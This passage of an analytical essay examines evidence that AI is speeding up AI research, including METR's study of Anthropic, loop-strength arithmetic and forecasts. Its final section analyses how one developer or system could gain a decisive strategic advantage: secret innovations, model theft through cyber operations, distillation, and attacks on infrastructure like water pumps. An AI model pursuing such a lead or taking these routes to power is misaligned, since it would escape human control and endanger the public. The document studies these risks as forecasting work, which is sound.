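| 6.5 | about 219,000 | 43 | at most 3.5 |

Progress in the field that needs only thinking lags far behind AI research, but it becomes infinite on the same date because the field's supply of labour does. This is close to a single explosion, although during the sixth year it would look more like a series. The field that needs trials is hardly affected, because no amount of thinking can replace the trials, even though its problems are no harder.

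The model's numbers are invented, and it assumes AI labour is useful in every field from the start. If a system can't yet do legal work at all, running more copies of it won't help. Removing the singularity, as Ord recommends, would also remove the date on which the fields catch up with one another.

The same unevenness can appear within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits overall progress, in line with Amdahl's law. Measured returns might be well above 1 during the spurt but would then collapse.

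The time each round of improvement takes also differs between fields. A program can test new code in seconds, but finding out whether a treatment prevents heart attacks can take five years. If each new treatment has to build on the results of the last trial, twenty years allow only four rounds of improvement, however many AI researchers work on the problem.

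## How much AI is speeding up AI research

All of these growth models need a figure for how much AI already adds to research at a real company. The most direct evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on staffing, compute, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

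The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. METR compared how fast this number rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

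The result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could describe progress as jumping once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continuing at the same pace. The internal models don't fit that description, and including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5.

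METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had considered this as one explanation for the Mythos jump, since Mythos seemed to be larger than Anthropic's earlier models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

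Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. Models working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

A year in which the pace of progress doubles could be a one-time speed-up or the start of an explosion. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If the speed-up happened only once, the index will gain another 19 points next year. If the pace multiplies by 1.9 every year, it will gain 36 next year and 69 the year after. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, so it sees a significant risk of further acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and it is not confident in this finding.

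### Why the estimate could be wrong

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the result. Even the researchers who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

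Evidence left out of Anthropic's public risk report may well point to a larger speed-up than the company had admitted. The public report, released in August, described the speed-up from AI as large but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company's models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

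The public figures are less stable than the confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper. If its earlier progress was really 13 points a year instead of 10, a current rate of 19 would be an acceleration of only about 1.5. Another possible reason is that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

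Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. Under the formula behind the Epoch index, going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark counts for about 18 times as much capability as going from 50% to 51%. A single faulty question in a test of a hundred could therefore noticeably change a strong model's rating. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's later update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

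METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and because a gain for one employee is not the same as a gain for the company.

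METR had raised similar doubts in May about a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR's review (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

Even so, a twelvefold gain for individuals could mean the company moves only twice as fast. Under Amdahl's law, if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and does nothing for the other 45%, the whole project goes about twice as fast. That 45% might consist of waiting for experiments, reviewing code and deciding what to try next.

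Self-reports also leave it unclear what people mean by "productive". Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold gain from Mythos. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a strict test of that claim. Anthropic would have to be just as happy to give up AI entirely if all its technical staff could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

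Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, for example, the eightfold increase is equivalent to less than a threefold increase in human-written code. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that if each line were as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model Kwa tried. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

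### Why the index cannot settle breadth

Even if METR's estimate of speed is exactly right, it doesn't show that AI is improving in every field. The index covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. It would rise by the same amount whether Claude was improving twice as fast at everything, including comforting a patient and negotiating a contract, or twice as fast at gradable tasks and no faster at anything else.

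A single number can also hide differences among the tasks it covers. If progress became 3.1 times as fast in mathematics but only 1.3 times as fast in each of coding and science, the average across the three fields would still be 1.9. Readers would need the separate scores to see whether one field was advancing faster than the others.

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Much of AI research is messy, so this limit matters for the self-improvement loop itself as well as for its effects. For example, a model can get faster at writing experiments without getting better at judging which ones are worth running.

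Anthropic could measure how broad the speedup is by having experts grade its old and new models' work on messy tasks, without knowing which model produced it. If performance on those tasks also began improving twice as fast after October 2025, that would be evidence of a general acceleration.

### Naam's calculation

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published six weeks before METR's study, Naam (2026) argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly, but without an intelligence explosion.

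Let g be the strength of the loop, the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement causes by making research more productive. If g is 1, each improvement leads to another of the same size, and the loop can keep going without outside help. A loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach that point has a g between 0.1 and 0.2.

A weaker loop still helps. One unit of improvement from human work leads to g more, then g² more, and so on, for a total of

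1 + g + g² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

The total is 1.11 if g is 0.1 and 1.25 if g is 0.2. Naam's estimate therefore implies that the loop would eventually make progress 11% to 25% faster than it would be without AI.

Naam thinks the loop is weak because research problems get harder as the field advances, and AI companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. In September, he saw no sign that progress was accelerating. He admitted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

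METR's data is evidence against the claim that there was no acceleration, at least at Anthropic. It also allows a rough check on the strength of the loop, by running the calculation backwards. The table shows the g implied by several possible values for Anthropic's pace relative to its earlier rate, assuming that AI caused 80% of the increase.

| Measured pace | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Strength of the loop (g) | How much stronger it must be to sustain itself |
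|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low case) | 1.24 | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.32 | 0.24 | 4.1 times |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
| 3.0 (METR's high case) | 2.60 | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

On METR's main estimate, the loop is at least twice as strong as Naam thought but less than half as strong as it would need to be. His lower figure of 5 roughly matches METR's low case. His upper figure of 10 would require a measured pace of only about 1.14, near the bottom of the range from METR's alternative analyses. Cunningham and colleagues' rough values put g at about 0.6, or less if companies exaggerate how much AI helps them.

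This check assumes that AI's effect on the pace of research has settled, but a year may be too short for the gains to feed back fully into further research. If so, g is higher than the table suggests. The check also treats g as fixed, but g could rise above 1 as AI takes over more of the research, and the calculation would then no longer apply. METR's data therefore casts more doubt on Naam's number than on his conclusion about the present, and it can't rule out a self-sustaining loop in a year or two.

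Naam replied to METR in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but says much of the rise in its public record came from catching up with the leading companies. Catching up is usually easier than leading, because others have already shown what works. Anthropic's catching up would also help explain why the estimate fell when METR included other developers.

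He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This would fit with ideas getting harder to find. If a company triples its research spending but progresses only twice as fast, each step forward costs 50% more than before.

This doesn't contradict METR's finding on compute, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Anthropic could have increased its spending on staff, data or experiments. Some of the new spending may also have gone on running AI agents, which would count both as an input and as help from AI. Naam notes that Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI, so their finding doesn't rule out a strong loop, but it suggests that the loop still needs a lot of outside money.

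### Success on real research tasks

Naam also uses records of AI's work inside companies. OpenAI has published how often its models succeed at research tasks of different lengths, and Google DeepMind released similar figures with its Gemini Argon model. Naam calculates that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes, while Google's do so on tasks that take about 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

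These times are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest. METR's time horizon for the same success rate had reached 4 hours by early 2026. Newer models' capability scores imply still longer horizons, which Naam estimates at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is partly because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave horizons about 3 times OpenAI's figure and 4 times Google's.

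Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. This makes the 33-fold gap more important than it would be if it stayed constant while both measures grew exponentially. The gap is about five doublings, so real-world horizons would reach today's benchmark figure in 20 months if they doubled every four months, but would take five years if they doubled only once a year. The benchmark figure would also have risen by then.

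Four months is a short period, but the data is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as a description of AI's independent work. It is a weaker argument against METR's doubling, because AI can help a lot with research without working alone for long. Suppose a researcher divides an eight-hour day into thirty 16-minute tasks, and AI attempts them all almost instantly and gets 24 right. If the researcher spends two minutes checking each result and redoes the six failures by hand, the day's work takes two hours and 36 minutes, about three times as fast as before. Few researchers could divide a whole day so neatly, but a doubled pace doesn't require AI that can work alone for a week.

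A loop that runs without people needs that kind of independence. If AI can still complete only short real-world tasks on its own, human attention will eventually limit how much more AI can speed up research. METR's evidence that AI is already useful is therefore compatible with Naam's evidence that it still needs close supervision.

### What forecasters concluded

Several forecasters had not expected such a large speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz, who was less surprised. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in Anthropic's records of how much research AI does. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The forecast assumes the last tasks will be no harder to automate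 than the earlier ones, but choosing research directions may well be harder than writing code.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, reached a similar conclusion in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All the forecasters who wrote the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

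Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree about which measurements to extrapolate. Judged by a capability index, a company is moving twice as fast, with no obvious obstacle ahead. But in records of everyday research, models need help after 15 minutes and are improving more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. Another year of internal data from several companies would make this disagreement much easier to settle.

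The AI Futures Project also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Evidence of faster research at one company supports this broader forecast only indirectly, because it requires the further assumption that automated AI researchers would soon find ways to improve AI in nearly every other field. Someone who expects specialised systems could accept the forecast for AI research and reject this one.

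Rapid AI progress in mathematics was a major reason Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he said that earlier in the year he would have put it at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His forecast therefore depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. A proof checker can verify a new proof in minutes, but testing an idea for training a large model may take weeks of expensive computing.

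The researcher Ege Erdil remained more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published two weeks later. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The 2029 outcome would require both a runaway loop and AI that surpasses experts in every field. Someone could accept METR's findings in full and still agree with him. For example, if they put the chance of a runaway loop before 2029 at 50%, and the chance that it would quickly produce such broad ability at 40%, the combined chance would be 20%.

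## Whether one developer or system would pull decisively ahead

METR's main estimate, that progress is about twice as fast as before, was for Anthropic alone. Anthropic will pull ahead if its rivals have not sped up as much, but the order of the leading companies may not change if they have all sped up.

### What makes a lead decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. A decisive lead is much the same thing from the point of view of the developers or systems left behind.

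As a first approximation, Bostrom argued that whether one project pulls ahead depends on how fast AI goes from human level to superintelligence. If this took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before a second one started. If it took decades, many projects would go through it together. At speeds in between, the outcome depends on how far apart the projects start. In one of his examples, the transition takes a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. Progress is slow for nine months, until the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and superintelligence follows three months later. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the fast stage.

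But rapid progress alone would not give one project a decisive lead. Two equally fast projects that started on the same day would finish together, and so would two projects if one stole the other's model halfway through.

History also suggests that a decisive lead is hard to gain. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not take over the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion in Katja Grace's (2014) reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

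### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a local explosion

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an intelligence explosion would be *local* to one project or spread through the whole economy. They debated it again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges.

Yudkowsky expected AI to go "foom" at some point. In his own summary, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one system would become far smarter within weeks or hours than anything else, and could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop. He thought a small group was more likely to build it than a large industry.

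Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself and plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community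 of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed to pull decisively ahead because the feedback loop from better tools to further improvements was too weak. A better computer mouse still left the thinking to the same human brains, whereas a self-improving AI would work on its own ability to think.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of the theory. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's whole list of conditions that make the best competitor much better than the rest, and added to it. A lead tends to grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when one win makes the next easier. It tends to shrink when competitors can see one another's work, share standards, buy inputs from one another or survive in separate niches. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than some earlier innovations mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

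In the passage of *The Age of Em* (2016) that Muehlhauser reproduced, Hanson again rejected a scenario in which a small team with tiny resources finds a powerful new AI architecture and keeps it secret. Within days to months, the team's system is better at theft or innovation than the rest of the world put together. Hanson compared this to "a super-villain comic book plot". Two of his fifteen objections are that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses and most economic progress does not come from basic research.

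Hanson's expectations about who would build advanced AI fit the development of language models better than Yudkowsky's. Large companies built the models at enormous expense, and several of those companies have stayed close to one another in capability. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of these models, and competitors adopted it. The transformer was a single important discovery of the kind Yudkowsky emphasised, but it spread as Hanson thought normal.

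Hanson did worse at predicting what kind of AI would arrive. He had praised Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts by hand, and *The Age of Em* describes a world where software copies of human brains arrive before comparable AI. Instead, one general design learned languages, programming and mathematics, mostly from text. This fits Yudkowsky's view better.

Yudkowsky's main prediction remains untested because it concerns an AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and AI still mainly assists human researchers at Anthropic. Years of close competition among companies run by people are only weak evidence about what would happen if AI took over most of that work.

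### The arithmetic of a lead

If a rival is L months behind and capability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

The table shows this factor for several lags and doubling times.

| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 64 |

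A developer with a six-month lead would have a system about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

If the doubling time stays the same, a leader that is 64 times ahead this month will still be 64 times ahead next month. The ratio grows only if growth speeds up. In the earlier growth model with r = 1.3, a project with a six-month head start is 1.3 times ahead after one year, 3.3 times after 5.5 years, and about 100 times after 6.5 years.

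The significance of these factors depends on what they measure. A developer with a 64-fold lead in efficiency can run 64 times as many copies of an equally capable system on the same chips. That would be a huge advantage in writing software, but perhaps not in negotiating with one head of state.

### How rivals catch up

The formula assumes a constant lag, but a rival can shorten it by copying the leader. With monthly doubling, cutting the lag from six months to two reduces the lead from 64-fold to fourfold.

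One way to catch up is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3 but doesn't come close to fully explaining its capabilities. Shared suppliers also help. According to the newsletter Interconnects, a few leading American developers pay very large sums for new training environments and datasets, and the companies just behind them, often Chinese, buy these later at a steep discount. Researchers also take what they know to new employers, and anyone can read published papers.

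Some of these leaks may shrink as AI takes over the research. Bostrom pointed out that an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project could get decisively ahead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world. In his model, each project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones. For example, the rest of the world might publish 100 innovations a month while the leader keeps 10 of its own secret and its nearest rival keeps 9. After a year, the leader can use 1,320 innovations and the rival 1,308, although the leader found only about 8% of the total.

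A lead of 12 innovations in 1,300 would worry few people. It would become serious if the secret innovations were much more valuable than the public ones, or if they helped the leader find more. Kokotajlo expects the second effect to widen the gap very quickly.

He also estimated how long a lead would have to be. He was fairly confident that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. If AI progress is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent of that thirty-year lead would be about four months to three years. Leaks and spying probably wouldn't speed up nearly as much, because people would still work in much the same companies and governments. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more, though he said he was not very confident in the argument.

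One of his examples is that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium, while a company that stole a finished model would only need chips to run it.

If the leader and its rival faced the same ceiling on capability, the rival would eventually catch up completely. In a simple example, each one's capability starts at 1, doubles every month and stops at 1,024, and the rival starts six months late. The leader reaches the ceiling in month 10, when the rival is at 16, and the rival reaches it in month 16. The leader is at least eight times ahead from month 3 to month 13, so it has ten months to turn its advantage into a more lasting one.

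### The gaps in late 2026

No company was far ahead in released models at the end of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, with 65 points at its maximum setting. At a more reasonable setting, the leading developers were tied at 62, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

*Open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, were some months behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time from the release of the first proprietary model that scored at least as well to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, by which time the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight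 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

A developer 93 days ahead would have about 1.2 times the capability of its rival if capability doubles every year, and about 8 times if it doubles every month. Nothing in the public data suggests that general capability is doubling every month, so a 93-day lead is not decisive.

Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months in the first part of 2026. A Mozilla report, which Tom's Hardware covered in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models could complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, so some of the apparent catching up may come from training on questions like those in the public benchmarks.

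The lag seems to have shrunk since 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten for most of the year before, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But Mowshowitz warns that "the months are denser now". If each month brings more progress than it used to, the followers may be closer in time but no closer in capability. The midpoint of the estimates fell from 8 months to 5.5. If progress is 1.4 times as fast as before, METR's estimate with all developers included, 5.5 months now contain as much progress as 7.7 months did then. At Anthropic's rate of 1.9, they contain as much as 10.5 months did.

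The lag could also grow again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, reported that tighter American rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation might put Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

All of these comparisons use released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, and METR's study included Anthropic models that the public could not use. If the leader's best private model is three months ahead of its public one, a rival that appears three months behind is actually six months behind, unless it has a better private model too. Keeping a model private also protects the lead, because outsiders need to query a model to distil it.

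### Turning a research lead into power

How much AI work a developer can do depends on its chips as well as its software. A leader with 20% of the world's AI chips would need software four times as efficient to match a coalition with the other 80%. If the leader's software were only 1.4 times as efficient, the coalition could do 2.9 times as much work as the leader. If it were 64 times as efficient, the leader could do 16 times as much as the coalition.

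Chips also limit what followers can do with a copied model. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's setup for running it lists at least 64 AI chips. Chips differ in speed too. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second and Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion, so on that measure alone, a Chinese company would need 25 Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

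In a September 2026 white paper, a group including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist estimates that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level at research. The group also lists limited compute, long training runs and diminishing returns among the factors that could prevent an intelligence explosion (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*).

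Even a very productive company would be small compared with the rest of the world. One estimate discussed in Grace's reading group was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Because war also requires soldiers and equipment, he thought it more likely that someone would seize a dominant company's assets by force than that the company would seize everyone else's. Another participant objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower the world's armies or steal faster than the economy grows.

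The physical inputs a developer would need depend on how it tried to gain power. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale points out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, but cyberweapons need only a computer. A developer with a ten-month lead could use a cyberweapon in that time, but it would probably struggle to design, test and mass-produce a new kind of aircraft.

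A lead might also grow through ordinary business. *Decisive Economic Advantage* distinguishes convergence in what models can do from convergence in economic outcomes, and discusses whether an early lead could compound. For example, the leader could earn most of the money and spend it on chips. There is some sign of this on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, but closed providers took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025. The figures are about a year apart, so they are only suggestive.

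### Leads in different fields

A system can lead overall and still trail in some areas. NDTV reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 had reached first place on Arena's coding leaderboard, even though it was months behind on broader measures. That month, Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* described GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as better at agentic tasks than anything available from Google.

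If self-improvement produced a series of specialised systems, one company might be far ahead in chemistry and another in law. Each would need things from the other, and Hanson lists both niches and mutual dependence among the conditions that keep competitors close. No company would then have a decisive lead unless its field gave it power over the rest.

AI research could be such a field. A company that was ahead only in AI research might use its automated researchers to build the best specialised systems in many other fields. This would work less well where progress depends on scarce data. A drug company with thirty years of unpublished trial results could stay ahead of a developer with much better AI, at least until that developer bought the results or ran its own trials.

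Cyber operations are different because they act directly on competitors. If one company is six months ahead in AI research and another is better at breaking into computers, the second may be able to steal the first one's model and erase its lead in a day. A company that led in both could steal its rivals' discoveries while protecting its own. The scenario Hanson found implausible combines these two abilities.

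But a lead in cyber operations may be hard to keep. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a report from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Defenders can use strong models too, and an attack stops working once they fix the flaw it exploits. A browser can update itself within days, while the controller on a water pump may run the same software for ten years. A six-month lead in finding flaws might therefore be of little use against browsers but very useful against a city's water supply.
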